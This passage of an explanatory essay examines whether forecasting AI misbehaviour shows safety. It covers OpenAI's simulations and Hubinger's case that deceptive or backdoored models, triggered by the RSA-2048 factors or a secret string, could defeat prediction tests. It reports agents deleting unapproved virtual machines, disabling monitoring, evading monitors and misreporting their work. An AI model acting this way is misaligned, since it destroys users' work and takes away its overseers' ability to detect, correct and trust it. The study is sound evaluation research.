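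They therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. To make these realistic, they gave the simulator a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When the agent runs a command that needs nothing outside the code, the simulator can run it on the copy and return the real result. It can also use the original record to reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave. The record is less useful when the new model approaches the task very differently.

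The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

This shows that GPT-5.4 could not spot the difference, but a difference could still affect behaviour. OpenAI checked this more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4, and found that the misbehaviour rates matched the real ones within the margin of error. Staff at an AI company use coding agents differently from the public, so these forecasts apply mainly to risks inside OpenAI.

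### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method with public data. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts.

Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is accurate enough to give a rough idea of which problems are common, but not to choose between two similar models.

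Outside auditors would also usually lack the model's private reasoning, which the graders read when they look for dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5x to 3.1x, a difference that could be due to chance. Auditors would still need the developer to give them the model before its release.

WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Williams and colleagues urge other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models. They also call for newer public collections that include tool use.

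### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

The method is most useful to outsiders if the developer publishes each forecast and later publishes the real rate. OpenAI has started publishing forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The figure covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected users to see a lower rate because other safeguards also block harmful replies.

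OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. OpenAI compared a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with real GPT-5.5 conversations, so any bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. In the simulation of Sol, disallowed sexual content was about 40% more common, at 0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%. Poor responses to users with mental health problems were about 40% less common, misrepresentation of completed work was about 30% less common, and calculator hacking did not appear. OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

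Some of these changes may be due to chance. OpenAI counted a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not adjust for the number of misbehaviours it tested. With 20 misbehaviours and no real changes, such a test could produce about two false alarms.

OpenAI also estimated the error from the environment by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2x for disallowed content and 1.5x for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. A developer can run this check before releasing the new model, so it can help someone decide whether to trust the forecast, but it leaves out the error from changed conversations.

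In the July card, OpenAI does not score its April forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. It said it would prioritise such comparisons in future cards. The harassment figures suggest that such changes can have a large effect. In April OpenAI forecast 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, and in July it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it simulated both in July, so most of the drop presumably comes from changes in how it measured the rate. A regulator that wanted to hold a developer to its forecasts would have to require it to keep the old graders and software running until it had measured the real rates.

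The July card comes closest to checking a forecast in its account of coding agents inside OpenAI. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. When staff then used the model, OpenAI's monitoring showed increases of a similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others and deleted work on those without asking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* attributes many of the observations about this overreach to deployment simulation. The agreement between the simulation and actual use is encouraging, but OpenAI reports it only in general terms, without a table of forecast and observed rates.

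OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's safety scores for disallowed content come from challenging prompts, and OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent ordinary use.

OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had detected misbehaviour by coding agents from their reasoning. If it did the same for Astra, some of the fall in flags could have occurred because Astra revealed less, rather than because it misbehaved less. A comparison with real use would not show whether this had happened if the same monitor labelled both sets of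 tasks.

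## The case that accurate prediction does not show safety

A judge can only score a forecast against observed behaviour. Evan Hubinger thinks this makes prediction a poor way to judge whether a powerful model would ever try to cause harm. He gave his reasons in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* in March 2023, three months before Turner's proposal, and argued for them again in the discussion of *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*. His objections led Turner to stop calling his own test sufficient.

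Hubinger is mainly worried about deceptive alignment. A developer could correctly predict a deceptive model's good behaviour on every test and still fail to predict when that behaviour will change. Skill at predicting test answers would help only if it also helped predict that change, and he sees no clear reason why it would.

### Inputs that nobody can write in advance

Hubinger argues that testers can't always solve this problem by including the dangerous case in the test, because they can't stage some cases. His example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody was publicly known to have found those primes when he was writing. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a computer can check a proposed answer for RSA-2048 almost instantly, but finding one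 was infeasible.

Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains the two factors of RSA-2048. The model can easily check for them, but testers can't write such a prompt without first factoring the number. A developer who always predicts good behaviour will therefore be right on every test that anyone can run, no matter how many prompts it has or how tight the tolerance is.

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, credits the example to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and explains how a deceptive model could use such a signal. It could treat every conversation as a test until it saw evidence that no tester could fake. Non-mathematical evidence, such as years of consistent company records, might also be easier to check than to forge. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks offer some reassurance, because GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at telling them from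 real ones. But a model that scores near chance on average could still be certain about a few tasks, and a cautious deceptive model would need only those.

The objection counts most heavily against predictions of what a model will tend to do, such as forecasts of misbehaviour rates. Abilities are harder to hide when developers train the model to use them, and Hubinger expects this to hold until models are well beyond human ability. The objection therefore counts less against Chan's procedure, provided that the tasks measure dangerous abilities and the developer has first trained the model on similar tasks.

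### Accuracy without understanding

Hubinger also doubts that accurate predictors need to understand the model. He wrote in 2023 that the best way to predict models in general is probably to study web text and practise guessing the next token. A developer who could use any method might train a similar model and see what it did. With either approach, the developer would not learn why the original model behaves as it does.

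In his exchange with Turner, he combined these points in one example. A superintelligent system has its own goal and predicts web text only because doing so serves that goal for now. It predicts so well that developers can ignore how it works and treat it as a perfect predictor of text. The accuracy of their predictions about the system then depends only on how well they can predict text themselves, and they would make the same predictions about a harmless system of equal skill. When the system finds a good opportunity to act against them, it stops imitating text and their predictions fail without warning.

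This is why Hubinger wants worst-case guarantees that don't depend on a narrow set of inputs, though he has no test that would provide them. He considered causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, scramble the activity of the other parts, and check whether the behaviour survives. But a claim that every part matters would pass automatically, and the researchers still have to choose inputs for the check. Using all the training data might help, though he was not sure it would be enough.

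He also suggested asking developers to correct a fault only by removing training data. Developers who succeeded would show some knowledge of what the model learns from each example, but he accepted that the retraining would cost too much. In July 2023 he listed the key assumption behind each type of test, and for tests of understanding he wrote "???". A regulator who accepts his criticism of prediction tests therefore has no replacement ready.

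### Turner's replies

Turner accepted that some dangerous models would pass his test, but he doubted that training would produce anything like the RSA-2048 model. He expected skill at predicting ordinary outputs to mostly carry over to other outputs, and he expected developers to miss some important cases rather than nearly all of them.

His first reply to the example of the superintelligent system was that its exact probabilities would leak information about how it works. He was very uncertain how much. The leak could be too small for a practical tolerance to catch. Say that a sincere text predictor would give a token a probability of 0.30, and the pretending system gives it 0.31 because of the extra work it is doing. If the judge treats all other tokens as a single outcome, the error is:

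0.31 × ln(0.31/0.30) + 0.69 × ln(0.69/0.70) = 0.01016 − 0.00993 = 0.0002 nats

This is about 200 times smaller than a tolerance of 0.05, so a developer who knew nothing about the pretence would pass the test. Someone might still notice a pattern in such small errors across thousands of prompts, but the test doesn't require anyone to look for one.

Turner also replied that developers would not start with a superintelligence, because they would have to predict weaker models first. If a weaker model deceived its developers clumsily, they might learn to recognise deception before it became dangerous. Hubinger partly agrees. He thinks ordinary tests of behaviour could help find the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study. But Turner's argument fails if weaker models don't show the problem.

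Finally, Turner proposed testing predictions after edits to the network's activations, the numbers its parts pass to one another as it runs. A tester could set one part's output to zero, insert activations recorded on a different prompt, or add chosen numbers to the activations. The developer would then have to predict the edited model's probabilities. This is a good answer to the shortcut of predicting from web text, because knowing what people write doesn't tell anyone how an edited network will continue a sentence.

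Editing the network might even help with inputs that nobody can write. A tester who knew which part of the network responds to the factors of RSA-2048 could switch that part on without knowing the factors. Finding that part would be the hard step, because a random edit would almost certainly miss it. Turner gave no procedure or tolerance for such a test.

Turner conceded the main point, that passing the test is not enough to justify release, but he still believed that Hubinger undervalued the test. Their remaining disagreement is about how much a pass should count alongside other evidence.

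### Models that are predictable only in tests

Hubinger's examples assume the developer is honest. One of Turner's readers described a developer who trains a model to behave very simply unless the prompt begins with a secret random string. The regulator doesn't know the string, so it tests only the simple behaviour, which the developer can predict easily. The reader compared this to Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Turner said this possibility concerned him.

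The string serves the same purpose as the factors of RSA-2048, except that a person chose it. If it consists of 20 random lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 600 billion years. An inspector with access to the training data and records would have a better chance of finding it, because the developer has to train the model to respond to the string.

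The same reader suggested training a model to imitate one particular person, who could then predict the model's output by saying whatever came to mind. Turner pointed out that his test requires predicting the probabilities of several tokens. People may know what they would say first, but they are unlikely to know that they would say it 31% of the time.

A tighter tolerance offers no protection against the secret string, because a model that behaves simply during tests can be predicted to any precision. A wider scope helps more. Fresh prompts stop developers from preparing an answer to each one, but a model may still recognise the test if the prompts share a distinctive style, and OpenAI found that traditional tests are easy to recognise. Prompts from real conversations are harder to identify as tests. Regulators can also measure a model's behaviour after release, much as they can test a car's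 exhaust on the road.

### How far counting words can go

Hubinger's claim that predictors can rely on their knowledge of text is partly testable. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared language models with rules that only count sequences of tokens in the training text. If a passage ends in "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows those words wherever they occur in the training text. Other rules ignore one of the words or accept any word in its place. A person could apply any of these rules without knowing anything about the model.

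For each prediction, Nguyen picked whichever of 378 rules came closest to the model's output. The chosen rule's top token matched the model's 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. He stresses that this method describes the model's predictions without explaining them. It also requires seeing the model's output first, whereas a real predictor has to choose a rule in advance. One fixed rule, which uses the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that also appears in the training text, matched 56.7% of the time on the stories and 43.9% on Wikipedia.

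Nguyen also measured the distance between the full sets of probabilities, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences. A distance of d implies a Kullback–Leibler error of at least 2d² nats. For the fixed rule on children's stories, the average distance was 0.466, so the average error was at least 2 × 0.466² = 0.43 nats. The match rates for the closest rule are slightly lower here because Nguyen chose that rule by this distance instead of by the largest single difference in probability.

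| Rule | Same top token, stories | Minimum error, stories | Same top token, Wikipedia | Minimum error, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule | 56.7% | 0.43 nats | 43.9% | 0.72 nats |
| Closest of 378, chosen afterwards | 78.0% | 0.15 nats | 65.0% | 0.30 nats |

Even when they are chosen afterwards, which gives them an unfair advantage, these rules miss a tolerance of 0.05 nats by a factor of at least three. This supports Turner's view that statistics about text stop being enough below some level of error. A test that scores only the top token is much easier to pass by counting. The fixed rule's match rates are close to the 50% achieved by Anthropic's 10-million-feature reconstruction, although the reconstruction was tested on a different model and harder prompts. A pass mark of 50% would therefore not distinguish developers who understand their model from those who count words.

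Nguyen's models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied models with up to 12 billion. They found that three simple quantities together explained up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that a model gives to words in ordinary English sentences. These quantities were how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to theirs.

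That figure is less damaging to Turner's test than it seems, because it is the highest from more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training, and larger models moved further from the statistics of short sequences as they trained. A small share of unexplained variance can also leave a large error. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the remaining 2% of the variance leaves a typical error of 3 × √0.02 = 0.42 nats, so the predicted probabilities are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

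But counting words is a weak form of the shortcut. Another company's language model would capture far more about text than word counts do, and Turner's test excludes it only through the rule on helper systems. Without such a rule, these results do not counter Hubinger's objection.

### Looking up answers to similar questions

In *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations* (2024), Thee Ho tried two ways to predict a model's answers without understanding how the model works. Ho asked nine models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say things like "It's important to be kind to others". The first method predicted a model's answer to a new question by averaging the log-probabilities of its answers to the stored questions closest in meaning. The second used other models' answers to the same question.

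The lookup's predictions correlated strongly with the models' answers, in some cases above 0.85. When Ho excluded every stored question with a similarity score above 0.8, where 1 is identical, the correlations fell by about 0.2. The lookup still predicted better than asking other models did in all but one case. The best match between any two models was 0.76, for two sizes of the same model family. A copy trained for the purpose, as Hubinger imagined, might do better.

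Ho then put the words "Hitler mode:" in front of every question. For most models, the stored answers to ordinary questions predicted the new answers poorly. On questions about agreeableness, where the prefix changed the answers most, some correlations were negative. Predictions stayed mostly accurate on questions about changes to the model's goals, where the answers had shifted little. The poor predictions recovered when the stored examples included questions with the prefix and Ho measured similarity by the model's earliest internal activity.

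This failure is specific to predictors that look answers up. A person who read the prefix would have guessed that the models would become less agreeable. The average similarity to the nearest stored question also fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, which was a warning sign. Predictors could decline to predict items below some level of similarity, and the regulator could treat those items as untested. However, the warning sign might not appear if the change were a short secret string in a long prompt.

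Ho's result is evidence against using a narrow scope, whatever the tolerance. A developer can score well on familiar questions by looking up past answers, but that score is poor evidence of how well it would predict answers to the same questions in a new setting. PredictaBoard's assessors also did worse on unfamiliar questions, so the problem isn't confined to Ho's unusual prefix.

### Asking models how they will behave

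Asking a model how it behaves would be an easy way to predict its behaviour if its answers were accurate. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about their attitudes and intentions, then tested how they behaved. One task measured sycophancy by checking whether a model would go along with other people's answers. The researchers ran each model under about 54 combinations of settings, such as standing instructions, and checked whether its self-reports and behaviour changed together.

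The first two columns of the table give the correlation between report and behaviour. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements under the same settings.

| Behaviour | Questionnaire in the same conversation | Questionnaire in a separate conversation | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
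| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in both arrangements, but behaved differently when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Users don't begin their conversations with a questionnaire, so the results from separate conversations matter for a release. In those results, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour across all the tasks combined. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

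On implicit bias, models gave more stereotyped responses when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. A predictor who knew about this reversal could use the reports to make good predictions, but anyone who took them at face value would expect less stereotyping where there was more.

The wording of the questions matters too. Kocielnik and colleagues got these results by asking about the specific behaviour they were going to test. Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 statements about habits typical of language models, such as flattery and needless refusals, instead of borrowing a human questionnaire. The models' self-reports matched their behaviour only for verbosity.

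These correlations are too low for a tight tolerance. Even the correlation of 0.53 for honesty leaves about 72% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A regulator should also not accept questionnaire answers as the output a developer predicts, because the developer could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about what the model does.

The gap may be wider for agents. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) describe a model that reads a short story about its own replacement and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at a real company would instead see lunch plans, a fire-safety document and an email about a new model, and would have to work out for itself that copying was possible. They have evidence that the two situations lead to different behaviour, but they regard it as preliminary.

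### Results that surprised researchers

Specialists may often be unable to foresee dangerous behaviour by reasoning about how a model was trained. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, encouraging users to harm themselves and stating that AI should enslave humans.

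Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones hidden among plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to a description by team member Owain Evans in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The survey helped rebut later claims that the results were expected. *On Emergent Misalignment* records Evans's reply that researchers who had not seen the results did not expect them. He told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect, but he also called the survey "little".

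The respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so their error can't be calculated and compared with a tolerance. They also had a harder task than most predictors in this field, because they had to judge the effect of training from a description, whereas a developer who replays conversations can observe the trained model. The survey is therefore strongest as evidence against approving a fine-tuned model on the grounds that its training data looks narrow. It supports Turner, who insists on a new test after every round of fine-tuning.

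The finding gives less support to his hope that developers would meet each problem in weaker models first. Weaker models showed emergent misalignment only slightly, so predicting their behaviour correctly would have given little warning. However, researchers now know what to look for, and the forecasting programs that Chen and colleagues tested on similar questions did modestly better than a constant forecast.

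The size of the effect is disputed. A reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, argued that the most striking results depended on hand-picked test questions. The cause is also less clear than it first seemed. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on harmless preferences about either aesthetics or toilet humour. On the same kind of test, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, were judged misaligned, similar to some published rates for models trained on harmful data. A developer who had learned from the first study to worry only about harmful data would not have predicted this result either.

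Accurately predicting the overall rate of misalignment would not show that a model is safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. A low overall rate could also hide a large shift in one behaviour. For example, one model might show each of eight behaviours in 2% of its answers to the relevant prompts, while another shows one behaviour in 16% and the rest never. Both average 2%, so a forecast of 2% would be correct for both models but would miss the behaviour that had become common in the second.

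## How many test items a tolerance needs

A tight tolerance is useful only if checking it is practical, and the proposals differ greatly in how many test items this takes. Turner expected a few hundred prompts to be enough. The judge can read the model's exact probabilities on each prompt, so the only random error comes from the choice of prompts. If a developer's errors average 0.03 nats with a standard deviation of 0.05, then with 200 prompts the 95% margin of error on the average is 1.96 × 0.05/√200, or 0.007 nats. That is narrow enough to distinguish an average of 0.03 from a tolerance of 0.05.

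Yes-or-no predictions like Chan's carry less information per item. If a developer gets 72% of them right and a control group gets 65%, the gap exceeds the margin of error only after about 340 tasks, assuming the two sets of results are independent. Measuring misbehaviour rates takes far larger samples, because the precision of a measured rate depends on the number of failures, and nearly all replies are harmless.

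### Counting failures

If a model fails in a fraction p of its replies, the chance that n independent replies contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance is 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n replies can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 replies without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 470,000 replies.

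The same rule limits Turner's test. If a developer makes no large error on 300 prompts, the judge can conclude only that large errors affect fewer than about 1% of prompts. If the developer mispredicted the model's behaviour on one prompt in 1,000, a test of 300 prompts would miss the problem 74% of the time.

To measure a rate, rather than put a ceiling on it, the tester has to see failures. With x failures, the natural logarithm of the measured rate has a standard error of about 1/√x, so its 95% margin is 1.96/√x. For the measurement to be within a factor k of the true rate, this margin can be at most ln k, which gives:

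failures needed = (1.96 / ln k)²

| Precision | Failures needed | Replies needed at 10 per 100,000 | Replies needed at 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 1.5x | 24 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1.1x | 423 | 4.2 million | 42 million |

The formula is rough when there are few failures. With eight failures, an exact calculation gives a range from the measured rate divided by 2.3 to the measured rate multiplied by 2.0.

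Confirming that an imperfect forecast meets a tolerance takes more replies than the table shows. If the forecast's true error is 1.5x and the tolerance is 2x, only a factor of 1.33x (2/1.5) is left for sampling error. The tester then needs about 46 failures instead of eight, or about 460,000 replies at a rate of 10 failures per 100,000.

Chance also affects OpenAI's published comparisons. Williams and colleagues measured disallowed self-harm content in GPT-5.4's replies at 3.7 per 100,000. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies contains about 26 failures, which gives a margin of about 1.5x. That is as large as the median error of the forecasts, so it can be hard to tell a good forecast from a mediocre one for the rarest misbehaviours.

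Whether a developer can afford such samples depends on the product. If it costs one cent to generate and grade a chat reply, 80,000 replies cost $800 and 4.2 million cost $42,000. If each agent task costs $5, the same numbers of tasks cost $400,000 and $21 million. A developer can easily check a 2x tolerance for a chatbot's more common faults, but checking a 1.1x tolerance for an agent's rare faults could cost more than the test is worth.

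### Dependent items and grading errors

These formulas assume that the items are independent. If a tester takes ten replies from each conversation, one odd conversation can produce ten failures. With a correlation of 0.2 between replies in the same conversation, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, from 80,000 replies to 224,000. Taking one reply per conversation solves this problem, but conversations from the same period can also resemble one another. Misbehaviour rates at OpenAI varied from week to week, so a larger sample from one week would give a more precise estimate of that week's rate but would not show the next week's.

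Grading errors also increase the number of replies a test needs. If a grader catches only half of the failures, the 3/n bound becomes 6/n, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 600,000 replies. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, half of the flags are false. A tester who knows the false-alarm rate exactly can subtract it, but needs about 160,000 replies for 2x precision instead of 80,000. If the rate is unknown, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias from false alarms. People can recheck the few replies the grader flags, but to find the failures it missed they would have to read some of the many replies it passed.

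A search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a weaker limit than 3/n. With 700,000 replies, 3/n is about 0.4 per 100,000, but the limit for new kinds in deployment simulation was about 3 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would notice a kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

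Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has a 9.5% chance of containing it. If users have 100 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day after release. A tester would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and 80 million to measure its rate within a factor of two.

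Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of a failure before it occurs in an ordinary test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt which the model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. It works as follows:

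1. Take a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
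5. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

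The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that one of them, the Gumbel pattern, applies here.

The tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. In most of the tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating replies. The forecasts for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten). With samples of 1,000 prompts, the average error was a factor of between 16 and 29. A few very bad forecasts raise these averages, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. About a third were too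 low.

A regulator would probably care more about the chance that at least one reply causes harm when the model answers each prompt once. Forecasts of that chance were off by about 20x on average. Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given danger level were off by 6x to 7x. All of these results beat a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, but none was close to meeting a tolerance of 2x. A developer could still use the forecasts as a warning that a failure absent from the test will probably appear in use.

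The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor measure of the probability of harm, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for the worst prompt fell to about 1.5x. But the worst prompts seem to have had fairly high probabilities, which leaves little room for large multiplicative errors. Generating the replies also uses up much of the saving, since 1,000 prompts with 100 replies each take 100,000 runs.

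The method assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, although attackers adapt to a new model. It also assumes that the small sample already reaches the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts but lacked the resources to test this.

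### Making rare failures common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to change the test so that failures become common, then correct for the change. Suppose a failure occurs on one prompt in a million, and a tester draws prompts from an altered source in which each failing prompt is 10,000 times as likely. About 100 of 10,000 prompts will then produce a failure. The tester weights each failure by 1/10,000, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. Seeing 100 failures without the altered source would take about 100 million prompts.

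Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on language models with one to four layers. They built random inputs from lists of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The importance-sampling method that worked better on the four-layer model started with a random input and changed one token at a time, favouring changes that made the target token more likely.

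They compared it with a method that doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. This method records the model's activations just before the output for about 65,000 ordinary inputs, then splits each record into the part along the direction that most favours the target token and the remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. The calculation is correct only if the two parts vary independently.

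On the four-layer model, the typical error was about 5x for importance sampling, about 9x for extrapolation from activations, and about 14x for guessing the same figure for every token. Even these errors are optimistic, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known answers, which a tester facing a real rare failure would not have.

Importance sampling would fail on Hubinger's model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, because the search would never find them. Wu and Hilton make a similar point with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate if all codes are about equally likely. They therefore remain interested in extrapolating from activations, despite its larger errors.

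Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that also accepts estimates of zero, so they did not need the fitted adjustment. Importance sampling often found no failures among the rarest events and returned zero. Extrapolation from activations tended to overestimate, with the largest bias for the rarest events.

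Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It draws artificial activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It then discards those below a threshold, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats this with a higher threshold until the target token is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage. If half survive each of 20 stages, the result is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

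The new method was less biased than the older extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for underestimates. The older one scored better when the penalty was severe, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A regulator with a one-sided tolerance might prefer it for the same reason.

Parulekar and Liu also show how hard it is to check such estimates. Wu and Hilton obtained their true probabilities from 4.3 billion runs for each set of inputs. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in that many runs, so the measured rate has a relative standard error of 48% and a 95% margin of roughly a factor of 2.6. Nobody has tested these methods on single-token events in large modern models. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds, so the estimates do not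 provide the worst-case guarantees that Hubinger wants.

### Rare replies to a single prompt

A model can refuse the same prompt thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests and five openly available models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

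Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so they used importance sampling on the model's replies:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. These numbers are the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless examples.
2. Bring the unsafe version closer to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.
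3. Draw about 1,000 replies from this version and have a grader mark the harmful ones.
4. Weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it, then average over all the replies.

If the original model would write a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁷ and the unsafe version would write it with probability 10⁻³, that reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

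Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. Most of their estimates were close to the ordinary ones. But at a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 ordinary replies contain about one failure, and the 95% range for a single failure is 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so the comparison can't show that the method is accurate within a factor of two at that probability. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference figures are less reliable for rare failures, and they left out requests for which the ordinary sample contained no failures.

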